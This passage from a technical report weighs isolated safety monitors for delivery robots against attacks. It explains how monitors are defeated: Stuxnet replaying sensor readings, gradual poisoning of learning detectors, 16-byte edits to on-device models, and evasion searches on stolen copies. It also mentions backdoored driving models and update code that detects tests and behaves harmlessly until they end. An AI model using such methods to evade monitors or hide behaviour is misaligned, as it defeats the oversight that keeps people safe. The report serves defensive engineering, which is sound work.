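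The precision was high because most of the test windows were infected, so it doesn't support Clark and colleagues' conclusion that there were few false positives. A working compounder is normally uninfected and produces 720 windows an hour. If 26% of them caused an alarm, staff would get almost 190 false alarms an hour. The real rate could be lower, because the normal recordings included starting up and shutting down, which a device in service does less often. Staff could also wait for many suspicious windows before acting. The researchers intended the system mainly for collecting evidence, and with these error rates it shouldn't be allowed to switch off a machine by itself.

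They also excluded attackers who design malware to escape this particular monitor. *Using Power-Anomalies to Counter Evasive* shows that such malware can imitate the power use of a normal program. The paper's detector is cheap, taking up 23% of a $30 programmable chip. In *DeepPower*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2020) first identify individual activities in the power signal and then check whether together they indicate an infection, so one odd reading should be less likely to cause a false alarm. They report high accuracy with real malware on household devices.

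Electromagnetic probes can give more detail. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, monitored each of a Raspberry Pi's four processor cores separately. They opened the case, placed a tiny coil near each core and trained a neural network to reproduce the signals of four normal programs. The monitor classified a new signal as abnormal if the network reproduced it badly.

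The detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a random abnormal sample as more suspicious than a random normal one, was above 0.995 on every core. However, the paper gives no false-alarm rate at any alarm threshold, and the researchers tested only one abnormal program, with the processor fixed at one speed. Signals were averaged over 15 milliseconds, and at one check per interval, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 40 false alarms a minute.

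Bae and colleagues note that some malware looks for security software and changes its behaviour when it finds any. That search cannot find an external probe, so the malware gets no direct feedback. It may still get indirect feedback if the operator disconnects the device after each alarm.

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that much of the research consists of laboratory demonstrations. Delivery robots would be harder to monitor than a compounder because their power use changes with every hill and parcel. Power monitoring might also be unable to detect a backdoor in the driving model, since the model performs much the same arithmetic whether it steers correctly or not.

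Operators can lose some of the benefit if they collect the alarms centrally. Clark and colleagues suggested that each outlet could send its readings to a central computer for classification. An attacker who took over that computer could hide every device's alarms at once.

### How much does independence help?

Suppose the driving model fails to avoid 1 in 100 dangerous obstacles, and the monitor also fails on 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

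0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. The monitor therefore makes the robot 100 times safer, although it is no more reliable than the driving model.

Now suppose that a tenth of each component's failures have a shared cause that disables both, such as a power fault. This shared cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other failures, with a probability of 0.009 for each component, are still independent:

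0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081

This is about 0.0011, or 11 times the figure for full independence.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.0011 |
| 50% | 0.0050 |
| All | 0.0100 |

In the 10% case, the shared cause accounts for more than nine tenths of the double failures. Halving the monitor's own separate failures would reduce the total only from 0.00108 to 0.00104, while halving the failures from the shared cause would reduce it to 0.00058. So the company would gain more from giving the monitor its own battery than from improving its software.

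Identical software is a particularly serious shared cause of failure. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, reports that the main concern about common-cause failure in nuclear plants' digital controls is software faults that exist in every identical copy. The established defence is design diversity, which means building the components in different ways. The rover had some diversity, since a neural network did the driving while the monitor followed simple rules. But both relied on distances from the same laser scanner, so a false reading could mislead both. Two neural networks trained on the same pictures would be even less diverse, and both might fail to recognise a flooded kerb.

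These calculations are only illustrative for a deliberate attack, because they assume that failures happen by chance, whereas an attacker looks for conditions in which both components fail. The backdoor sticker described earlier would create such conditions if it also defeated a camera-based monitor. Anderson made a similar criticism in 1972, writing that designers had built their controls to contain accidents and had dismissed the idea of a deliberate attack.

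The chance that an attacker takes over both the driving computer and the monitor also depends on how the two are connected. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking over each one. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.01%. If technicians service both with the same laptop, an attacker who takes over that laptop may be able to change both, and the chance could be close to 1%. If changing the monitor requires a separate visit to each robot, a remote attacker's chance may be far below 0.01%.

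### What the argument assumes

Anderson's design assumed reliable identification of users, physical protection, secure communications and working hardware. The case for a local monitor depends on similar assumptions. The monitor must be sound when it leaves the factory, because isolation also preserves any flaw or backdoor already in it. It must also have no forgotten connection, such as a service port or a data cable to the driving computer. Stuxnet and Triton, malware that attacked industrial plants, both reached controllers through the computers engineers used to program them.

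The monitor's sensors must give accurate readings, and an attacker who controls the driving computer must not be able to alter them. If the monitor gets the robot's speed from the driving computer, a hijacked driving computer can report 1 m/s while the robot travels at 3 m/s. The monitor would then trigger a stop only when the obstacle was 0.75 metres away, although the robot needs 2.85 metres to stop.

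The limits must also stay correct as conditions change. If wet pavement halves a robot's braking deceleration, the robot needs 2.4 metres instead of 1.4 to stop from 2 m/s, so a monitor set for dry ground would act too late.

Finally, a safe action must exist, and the monitor must be able to take it. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot on a pavement, but it may be dangerous on a railway crossing. A drone can't safely switch off its motors in the air, and a patient may need an infusion pump to keep running. Monitors for these machines need a more capable backup controller, which is harder to keep simple enough to verify.

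## How can a disconnected monitor still be defeated?

A monitor without a network connection can't receive remote commands, but people still bring files to it, it still reads its sensors, and an attacker may be able to buy or steal an identical copy. The monitor can also break down without anyone noticing. Attackers have carried malware into real isolated plants, but the evidence for misleading, altering or studying a learned monitor comes mostly from experiments.

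### Malware that people carry in

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malware built to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, but engineers still had to bring in files. Stuxnet spread on USB sticks and inside project files for the Siemens software that engineers used to program the controllers. On a computer with that software, it changed the controllers' programs and hid the changes from anyone inspecting them there. How it first got into the plant is still uncertain. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped bring it in, which would make it an insider attack as well.

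One version attacked the centrifuges' protection system, which was a monitor in the sense used here. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control, found that this version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The original protection program kept running but received the recorded readings, and the operators' screens also showed normal values. The attack worked because the air gap stopped network traffic but not the files that engineers needed, and because the protection program got its readings through a controller that the attackers had already changed. A pressure gauge wired to its own display would have shown the real pressure.

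The Triton attack of 2017 targeted a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which were designed to shut down the process in dangerous conditions. The controllers were supposed to be separate from the rest of the plant, but engineers programmed them from a workstation on a network that the attackers could reach. The attackers took over the workstation and used it to send their own code to the controllers. Each controller also had a physical key switch that could block new programs, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed them. The attack became known only because the attackers apparently made a mistake, which caused their code to fail one of the controllers' internal checks and the controllers to shut down part of the plant.

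In October 2024, the security company ESET reported that an espionage group it calls GoldenJackal had attacked a European government organisation with tools designed to steal files from air-gapped computers. Malware on a connected computer copied itself to USB sticks, disguised as a folder. If somebody opened the folder on an isolated computer, the malware copied files from that computer onto the stick. When the stick was plugged back into the connected computer, the malware there sent the files out. The group was after documents rather than sabotage, but the same stick could have carried a program that changed a monitor.

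The technician who brings signed files to the hypothetical company's fault monitors carries a laptop that also connects to the office network, much like the programming computers at Natanz. A signature protects the monitor only if the monitor itself checks it and the signing key isn't on the laptop. It doesn't protect against an insider who is allowed to sign releases, unless the monitor requires two people's signatures.

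### Gradual changes to what counts as normal

An attacker who controls the driving computer can gradually teach a self-learning monitor to accept overheated motors. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far such an attacker can get against a very simple detector.

The detector computes the average of its normal readings, called the centre, and raises an alarm when a new reading is further from the centre than a fixed distance, called the radius. It also learns from each reading it accepts:

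new centre = old centre + (new reading − old centre) ÷ n

Suppose a robot's fault monitor keeps n = 1,000 readings in memory and has a centre of 60 degrees and a radius of 10 degrees, so it accepts motor temperatures from 50 to 70 degrees. The attacker wants it to accept 75 degrees. A reading of 75 would raise an alarm, so the attacker runs the motor at 70, just inside the limit. The centre moves to 60.01 and the limit to 70.01. The attacker then runs the motor at 70.01, and so on. Kloft and Laskov proved that this is the attacker's best strategy. If all the readings come from the attacker, the limit reaches 75 after 500 readings, which takes a little over eight hours at one reading a minute.

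A detector that never forgets is harder to move, because each new reading counts for less as the memory grows. An earlier analysis had found that the attacker's work then grows exponentially with the distance. The table applies both results to a monitor that starts with 1,000 readings:

| Shift of the centre | Hostile readings needed, fixed memory of 1,000 | Hostile readings needed, growing memory |
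|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees (half a radius) | 500 | About 650 |
| 10 degrees (one radius) | 1,000 | About 1,720 |
| 20 degrees (two radii) | 2,000 | About 6,390 |
| 50 degrees (five radii) | 5,000 | About 147,000 |

But a detector with ten years of readings would also take years to adjust to a new type of wheel, so letting the memory grow loses much of the benefit of learning. Kloft and Laskov also tested a detector with a fixed memory that always discards the old reading most similar to the new one, to try to keep its data varied. This didn't help much in simulations. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of hostile readings, and with many measurements per reading it moved about as fast as before.

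The result is much better for the defender if the attacker supplies only some of the data. Let ν be the attacker's share of the readings. Each hostile reading pulls the centre away from its original position, and honest readings pull it back, more strongly the further it has moved. After i readings, the expected shift, measured in radii, is

(1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i) × ν/(1 − ν)

The first factor rises from 0 towards 1 as the attack continues, so the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν). With a 20% share, the fault monitor's centre moves by about 1.4 degrees after 1,000 readings and 2.45 after 5,000, and levels off at 2.5.

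| Attacker's share of readings | Largest expected shift, in radii | In the example | Highest temperature accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 degrees | 70.5 degrees |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.5 degrees | 72.5 degrees |
| 50% | 1 | 10 degrees | 80 degrees |
| 90% | 9 | 90 degrees | 160 degrees |

To get 75 degrees accepted, the attacker needs a shift of half a radius and therefore a third of the readings.

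Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and 20 kinds of attack on web software. With full control of the data, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the original training examples before the detector accepted the attack. With partial control, the attacker's calculated share of the traffic had to be between 5.5% and 15.2%, depending on the attack. A simulation of one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2% succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%, consistent with the formula.

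The formula assumes that the detector always learns from honest readings, even after the centre has moved. In practice, some honest readings fall outside the shifted limits, and the detector rejects them just when they would have pulled the centre back. The longer version of the paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), drops this assumption and adds a defence. The operator measures how often the detector raises alarms on normal data. If this false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the operator restores an earlier, safe version and switches off learning for a while. The largest expected shift is then

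(ν + α(1 − ν)) ÷ ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the readings and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, slightly more than the 0.053 from the simpler formula.

These limits protect a busy web server better than a single robot. A web server has many honest visitors, so controlling 15% of its traffic may be expensive. An attacker who has taken over a robot's driving computer decides how hard the motors work all day, so nearly all the readings are hostile and ν/(1 − ν) has no useful limit. The false-alarm defence can still work if the monitor keeps a sample of readings from the factory. Once the monitor accepts only 55 to 75 degrees, it will raise alarms on factory readings between 50 and 55, which shows the centre has moved. But a hot summer could produce the same shift. A fixed maximum temperature that learning can't change is a simpler protection.

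### Poisoning a detector that learns patterns

Many detectors learn how several measurements vary together, and an attacker can distort that pattern without moving the average much. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a detector that monitored the links of a large backbone network for floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector learned these patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic didn't fit them.

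The attacker first sent extra traffic, called chaff, along the route of the planned flood. The chaff made traffic on that route vary more, and the detector treated the added variation as one of the normal patterns. The real flood then fitted the distorted patterns and left too little unexplained traffic to raise an alarm. The researchers compared attackers who knew nothing about the network, attackers who knew the current traffic on one link, and an unrealistically powerful attacker who also knew future traffic everywhere. All three could evade the detector much more often after adding moderate amounts of chaff.

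Engineers usually retrained this detector every week, after removing any traffic that had raised an alarm. The researchers exploited this with an attack they called "Boiling Frog", which added a little more chaff each week. Each new detector learned from data that the previous, slightly distorted one had accepted. The attack took longer but needed far less chaff, which made it harder to notice.

The defence, also called Antidote, replaced the usual measure of variation with the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values hardly affect. It is the median distance of the readings from their median. For the readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11, it is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.7. If an attacker changes the last reading to 50, the median absolute deviation stays at 1 but the standard deviation rises to 16. The researchers also set the alarm threshold to allow for more frequent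 large deviations in normal traffic. Poisoning then had little effect on the detector, and the change reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. Four of the team described the work again in a book chapter, *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), and added that the new detector raised far fewer false alarms than the original when both were poisoned.

Like the median in robust aggregation, this defence needs most of the data to be honest, so it has the same weakness on a robot whose driving computer is hostile. Later work examines poisoning of other detectors. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of poisoned examples that would defeat three other common methods, so an operator can compare their resistance before choosing one. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, by Kravchik, Demetrio and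 colleagues, studies neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and retrain on data from normal operation. The attacker sends false signals from corrupted sensors during retraining. This is closer to the robot's situation than a backbone network is, because the attacker needs no connection to the detector, only control of something it measures.

### Changing the stored model

An attacker who can write to a monitor's storage doesn't need to mislead it over many weeks. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files and related data from Apple's phones, tablets, computers and television boxes. The models are fixed and run on the device, though they aren't safety monitors. They do jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting when to finish charging a battery. The study tested how well the device protects them.

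The researchers altered two models on a virtual iPhone running on another computer. They had jailbroken it, removing the restrictions that keep users out of the operating system. The first model chooses between grouping events and showing the most recent ones. Changing 16 bytes of its parameter file, the size of four parameters, reversed its answer on 7 of 8 test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. The second model predicts whether a user will engage with a widget. Reversing the signs of 64 bytes of its parameters changed every test answer from "not engaged" to "engaged". The device loaded both altered files, and the researchers found no check on the parameters during loading.

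Apple also protects these files by keeping them on a sealed part of the storage that nobody can normally write to, and the device verifies the seal when it starts. On the jailbroken device, the researchers could suspend the seal and change the models, but only until the next restart, which restored the originals. They argue that an attacker who controls the startup process could make such changes permanent. Without that control, an attacker with full administrator rights on an ordinary phone could read the sealed models but not rewrite them.

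Eleven of the files in the study, copies of three different models, were marked as updatable, meaning that a device can retrain them on its owner's data. Agyemang and colleagues argue that a platform that lets such models change without checking a signature can't distinguish legitimate personalisation from tampering. The reasoning is sound, because a signature made at the factory can't cover parameters that the device learns later. But the experiment didn't demonstrate an attack through the update mechanism. When the researchers corrupted the folders that describe how to retrain these models, the predictions stayed the same, because the device read the original parameter files.

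They also loaded the altered models themselves and recorded the changed predictions, but didn't observe any of Apple's own system programs acting on an altered model. They didn't report the missing check to Apple, because exploiting it requires deep access to the device. The study is therefore good evidence that a tiny change can reverse a model's decisions while the model appears to work normally, but weak evidence that an attacker could do this to an ordinary phone.

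Agyemang and colleagues recommend comparing each model's hash with a trusted value whenever the device loads it, which would have caught all their successful changes with little overhead. For a robot's fault monitor, the trusted value and the program that checks it would have to be in memory that a technician's laptop can't rewrite. Otherwise, someone who could replace the model could replace the check too. A monitor that keeps learning needs a different safeguard, such as fixed limits on how far each parameter may change.

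### Searching a copy for blind spots

An attacker with a copy of a monitor can search for inputs it misses without changing the monitor, which security researchers call evasion. Suppose a learned fault monitor misses one in 10,000 randomly chosen dangerous conditions. A fault that arises by chance is then very unlikely to escape it. But an attacker who steals one robot and copies its monitor to a computer will need to test only about 10,000 random dangerous conditions, on average, to find one it misses. At ten tests a second, that takes about 17 minutes, and no alarm reaches the company.

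The search can be faster if the attacker can read the parameters and use them to calculate which small changes to an input lower the alarm score most. Agyemang and colleagues found readable parameters in 368 of the 1,137 Apple files. Encrypting the parameters would make them harder to read, but the attacker could still test inputs on the stolen robot.

Robots with the same monitor have the same blind spot, so isolation doesn't remove this common cause of failure. In the Apple study, for example, the text-message filter for Indian English correctly sorted all 20 messages in a small test. When the researchers inserted invisible characters into the messages, the filter changed its answer on 13. Identical copies of the filter from an iPhone, an iPad and the virtual phone gave the same wrong answers. A second model, which sorted the same messages into finer categories, changed its answer on 10.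 Only two of the 20 messages kept their original labels from both models.

Twenty messages are too few to estimate how often this would work on real messages, and the researchers ran this test on desktop software, not on the phones. But the perfect score on unaltered messages shows that ordinary testing can miss vulnerability to evasion as easily as it can miss backdoors. Removing invisible characters before classification would probably stop this trick, although the researchers didn't test that.

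There is little research on protecting on-device models against inputs designed to fool them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works published between 2019 and 2025. About a third of the attack papers dealt with such inputs, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defence papers were about preventing model theft, the subject of only about a quarter of the attack papers. The review covers only work specifically about on-device models, so it would have left out general methods for making models harder to fool. Some of those methods may also work on a small monitor if it has enough computing power.

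A simple temperature limit has no blind spots of this kind, but an attacker who reads the limit from a stolen robot can stay just below it. That evasion is acceptable if engineers set the limit so that every temperature below it is safe. A learned monitor for worn bearings comes with no guarantee that everything it accepts is safe.

### Failing without anyone noticing

A fault monitor with nothing to report behaves like one that has stopped working. A silent monitor's sensor may have come loose, its program may have stopped, or someone may have raised its limits. The robot still delivers parcels, so the company may find out only when a motor overheats and the monitor doesn't react.

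Suppose that 5% of the working monitors fail each year and that nobody tests them. After five years, about 23% have failed, which is more than 2,200 of the 10,000 robots. If technicians test every monitor at fixed intervals and repair those that have failed, then for small failure rates

average share not working ≈ yearly failure rate × years between tests ÷ 2

A yearly test leaves an average of 2.5%, or 250 robots, without a working monitor at any time. With a daily test, the average is less than one robot. The monitor can run a daily test itself without a network. Before the robot leaves the depot, a circuit sends the monitor a signal that imitates an overheated motor. The robot can move after the test only if the monitor responded by cutting the power.

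The company can also design the power switch to stay closed only while the monitor keeps sending a regular signal. If the monitor's program stops, the robot stops. But the signal shows only that the program is running. The protection program at Natanz was running when it received recorded readings. A monitor with altered limits could also send its signal on time for years. The daily test would detect raised limits if it used a temperature just above the correct limit, but it couldn't detect a blind spot that nobody knew about.

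Some failures become visible only when somebody compares many monitors. Suppose a working monitor raises an average of four alarms a year, at random times. The chance that it raises none in a year is e^(−4), or about 1.8%, so about 180 of 10,000 working monitors would be silent by chance. Over two years, the chance falls to 0.03%, and only about three would be silent. If 50 monitors on the same street had raised no alarms for two years, the company would have good reason to inspect them. It can make this comparison only if it collects the alarm records, either through an outbound link or when technicians visit.

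Somebody also has to interpret the alarms correctly. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the Triton attack, later said that the plant's safety controllers had caused a shutdown two months before the one that exposed the attackers. The people who examined the earlier shutdown treated it as an equipment fault, and the plant restarted with the attackers still in its systems.

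## What arrangements lie between full connection and isolation, and what do the rules require?

The hypothetical robot company has options between a permanent two-way link and no link at all. It can let a fault monitor's alarm records out without letting commands in, or give the monitor its own signing keys. It can test each new driving model on the robot itself, release it to a few robots first, or hold it back for several days. Each arrangement still allows some attacks and has a drawback, usually delay. Several legal rules also limit the choice by requiring manufacturers to keep their products repairable.

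### Data out through a one-way link, updates by hand

A data diode is hardware that lets traffic flow in only one direction. A typical design has a light source on the monitor's end of an optical fibre and only a light detector on the network's end. The monitor can send records, but the network's end has no transmitter, so no stolen password or software flaw can reverse the flow. A diode that points inward instead keeps secrets from leaking out but lets a false update in.

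With an outward diode on every fault monitor, the company can compare alarm records from 10,000 robots and find monitors that have stopped reporting, while remote attackers still can't change a monitor's software or limits. The diode doesn't protect the monitor from false sensor readings or from infected files that technicians carry in, which is how Stuxnet reached its targets. It also doesn't protect the shared pool, because a hijacked robot can still send false data out.

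Ordinary network connections rely on acknowledgments from the receiver, which a one-way diode can't carry. The monitor has no way to detect whether a record arrived, so it has to send each one several times. If the link loses 1% of records at random and the monitor sends each one three times, about one record in a million fails to arrive (0.01³).

The larger burden is labour. If each visit takes half an hour, updating 10,000 monitors takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one technician's work. That may be acceptable for monitors updated once a year, but not for a driving model updated every month.

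### Separate keys, suppliers and schedules

If one key signs both the driving model and the monitor's software, a thief who steals it can replace both. If each has its own key, kept in a different building by different staff, a single theft lets the thief replace only one of them. Separate suppliers also reduce the chance that both components contain the same programming mistake.

Updating the two components on separate schedules helps with accidental errors. If the company updated both on the same day, neither new version would have a track record in service, and a mistake in the shared release process could damage both.

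This arrangement fails wherever the separation is incomplete. Two suppliers may use the same free software library, and one technician's laptop may hold the passwords for both components. The company also has to pay two teams and keep their work compatible. For example, a new type of wheel may come with a new driving model but trigger false alarms in the old monitor until the monitor is updated a month later.

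### A local acceptance test with rollback

A robot can also test an update itself before using it. It keeps the working model in one part of its storage, installs the new one in another, and runs the new one on stored test scenes. If the new model passes, the robot switches to it but keeps the old one. If the new model then crashes or fails to report within a set time that it is working properly, a separate timer circuit restarts the robot with the old model.

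The company will already have tested the model at headquarters, but a robot can add test scenes from its own streets. A new model may perform better on average across the fleet but worse on one steep, cobbled road. With 500 test scenes, a fault that affects 1% of similar scenes has a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.99^500). A fault that affects 0.1% has only a 39% chance.

Like the company's own tests, this test will probably miss a backdoor. Someone who steals one robot can also read the company's standard scenes and train a harmful model to pass them. If an update contains program code as well as parameters, the code might detect the test and run harmlessly until it ends, so the update shouldn't replace the test program or the timer.

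Rollback also conflicts with the rule that a robot should reject old versions. A reasonable compromise is to allow rollback only to the previous version, and only during a trial period. When the trial ends, the robot raises the lowest version number it will accept. The remaining drawbacks are extra storage, upkeep of the test scenes, and the occasional rejection of a good update because it behaves differently from the old one.

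### Staged release

In a staged release, the company sends an update to a small group of robots, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If a fault appears on a share p of robots, independently of one another, then a trial on n robots reveals it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Robots in the trial | Fault on 1 robot in 10 | Fault on 1 in 100 | Fault on 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
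| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, if a fault has probability p of appearing in any one robot, a trial needs about 3/p robots for a 95% chance of seeing it. A fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers on a huge scale, would almost certainly have appeared in a very small trial.

Staging protects much less against rare faults. A fault that occurs in 1 robot in 1,000 would affect about ten robots in the whole fleet, three of them during a trial on 3,000. The company would spare seven robots by delaying the update for the other 7,000.

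The percentages also assume that the company notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, the chance of detection with 3,000 robots falls from 95% to 78%. Some faults appear only when a particular robot meets a particular situation. Suppose the new model mishandles an event that occurs once per million operating hours, as in the earlier flooded-kerb example. If 3,000 robots each work 4,000 hours a year, there is about a 21% chance that any of them will meet the event in a given week. Testing only robots from one dry, flat town would also reveal little about how the model handles hills and rain.

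A backdoor can stay hidden through every stage if the attacker doesn't trigger it. Staging also fails to contain a hijacked update server if the server decides which robots belong to which stage, because an intruder can put them all in the first. The robots have to enforce the stages themselves, for instance by each waiting a fixed number of days after it first receives a file. The wait should not depend on a release date written in the file, since someone who stole the signing key could backdate it.

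### How long should an operator wait?

An operator can also delay an update without running a trial, in the hope that other people will find the faults. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, asked when a computer administrator should install a security patch. A patch may be defective, and the chance of installing an undiscovered defect falls as other users try it. Meanwhile the chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw rises. They recommended patching at the earliest time when

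chance of a bad patch × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from it

To estimate the first chance, they examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Twenty-four had no patch to assess. Suppliers later revised or withdrew 20 of the other 112 patches, or 18%. The median time before an announcement that a patch was bad was 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days because a few defects took very long to surface, in one case 500 days. Discoveries of new problems fell noticeably after 10 days and again after 30, so they suggested those as good times to patch.

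Both numbers are based on only 20 bad patches from more than two decades ago. Beattie and colleagues had no usable measurements of the chance of a break-in and left each administrator to estimate it. They intended their advice for people without the resources to test every patch at once.

There is also a problem with the rule itself. The paper describes the point where the two expected costs cross as the point of lowest total risk, but this isn't true in general. An extra day's wait is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected cost of a bad patch by more than it increases the expected cost of a break-in. As an illustration, suppose that 18% of patches are bad, that half of the undiscovered bad ones come to light every 17.5 days, that installation is free, and that a break-in costs five times as much as a bad patch:

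| Chance of a break-in per day | Day on which the two expected costs are equal | Day with the lowest total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 39 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 9 |
| 0.2% | 11 | 0 (install at once) |

In the last row, an administrator who followed the crossing rule would wait 11 days and raise the expected total by about a quarter. Waiting helps when attacks are unlikely or bad patches are common, but it can quickly become the worse choice once attackers start to use the flaw.

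### Waiting periods for software packages

Recent evidence on waiting to install updates comes from the public indexes where programmers get ready-made software components, called packages. In a common attack, somebody steals a package author's login and publishes a malicious version, which automated tools then install in thousands of projects. In September 2025, attackers did this to chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the malicious versions were available for about two hours.

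Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 such incidents between 2018 and 2026, involving 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for at most two and a half days. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out all but one, whose removal time is unknown. A three-day wait would therefore have done as well as a seven-day wait on this sample.

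The security engineer William Woodruff found a similar pattern in his review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week, according to the blog post *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

In July 2025, GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, added an optional waiting period to Dependabot, its tool for proposing package updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted it by the end of April 2026. Of the general delays in use, 64.3% were seven days. GitHub then made three days the default for routine updates, as described in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately, which avoids the worst risk of waiting, because attackers can use a published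 repair to find the flaw.

A simple wait did better than a more elaborate check, an optional rule in the package installer pnpm. The rule refuses a release if an earlier release of the same package came with stronger evidence of its origin. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, it flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, and the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence. It also blocked a genuine security fix, version 6.3.1 of the package semver, which a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older series. Blocking that fix caused 14 of the 16 installation failures among the 1,000 most popular packages.

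These figures probably overstate the protection, because they cover only attacks that somebody discovered. GitHub concedes that a waiting period does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainers, or a compromised build system.

Another objection, made in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, is that people who wait rely on others to install first and discover the attack. Beattie and colleagues noted in 2002 that their advice would work much less well if everybody followed it. However, automated scanners and security researchers can examine a public package without waiting for anyone to use it, which weakens the objection.

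The objection is stronger for a fleet with a private model. Thousands of strangers can inspect a public package, but nobody outside the robot company tries its new driving model. If all 10,000 robots wait three days, the delay reveals no driving faults. The company must combine the delay with a staged release, so that faults can show up in the first group before the other robots update.

Delay alone can still help against a hijacked update server. The malicious eScan update went out for about two hours, so a one-day wait on users' computers would have given the company time to cancel it. But an intruder who controls the server can also block the cancellation. Robots are safer if, after the wait, they install an update only once they receive a second confirmation signed with a different key. The company can skip the wait for urgent repairs, as long as someone who steals the ordinary key can't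 label a file "urgent".

### The December 2025 guidance on industrial control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025) contains advice from nine government agencies in seven countries on several of these arrangements. ASD's ACSC is Australia's national cyber security centre. Operational technology means computers that control physical processes, such as those in power stations and waterworks. The advice is voluntary, and the agencies present it as good practice without test results.

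The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes selected data or summaries out to the AI system, which gets no standing access into the plant. For data sent to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and a holding area that staff can audit. A push design can be weaker than a data diode, because if the plant opens an ordinary two-way connection to send its data, replies can come back through it, and a hijacked server might exploit a flaw in the program that reads them. The agencies also tell plant owners to ask suppliers whether a product can work without continuous access to the internet or the supplier's cloud.

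CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners want operators to update and validate models regularly and to refine them with new data from the plant. They say testing should begin on dedicated equipment, move to realistic systems outside production, and only then continue in the working plant. A plant with a one-way outbound link can follow this advice, but it needs a separate, controlled way to bring in validated updates. The guidance covers sending data out in much more detail than bringing models in.

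The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, citing unreliability and invented answers. The wording doesn't clearly exclude every learned model, and elsewhere the guidance lists possible uses for small, pre-trained models on local controllers, including detecting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state. The agencies also recommend limiting active control by AI without a person involved, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The learned bearing monitor described earlier, which can't override the fixed limits, could fit this advice.

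### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements that connect directly or indirectly to another device or a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to deal with vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period of normally at least five years, and generally provide security updates free of charge. Where technically feasible, they must supply these separately from updates that change a product's functions, which would let users install repairs immediately and delay new features.

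The Act also calls for automatic security updates by default "where applicable", with a way to opt out or postpone them. According to its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law), this doesn't apply to products whose users wouldn't expect automatic updates, especially in industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations. Type-approved vehicles and medical devices fall outside the Act because they have their own rules.

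Two UN vehicle regulations have applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from their own servers and update systems. They must keep monitoring for attacks after the vehicle is on the road and be able to analyse them using vehicle data and logs.

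Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a managed process for software updates, protect the updates' authenticity and integrity, and record which software each approved vehicle type uses. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Part of the rollback arrangement is therefore compulsory for over-the-air updates, but manufacturers don't have to send updates that way. The United States doesn't apply either regulation.

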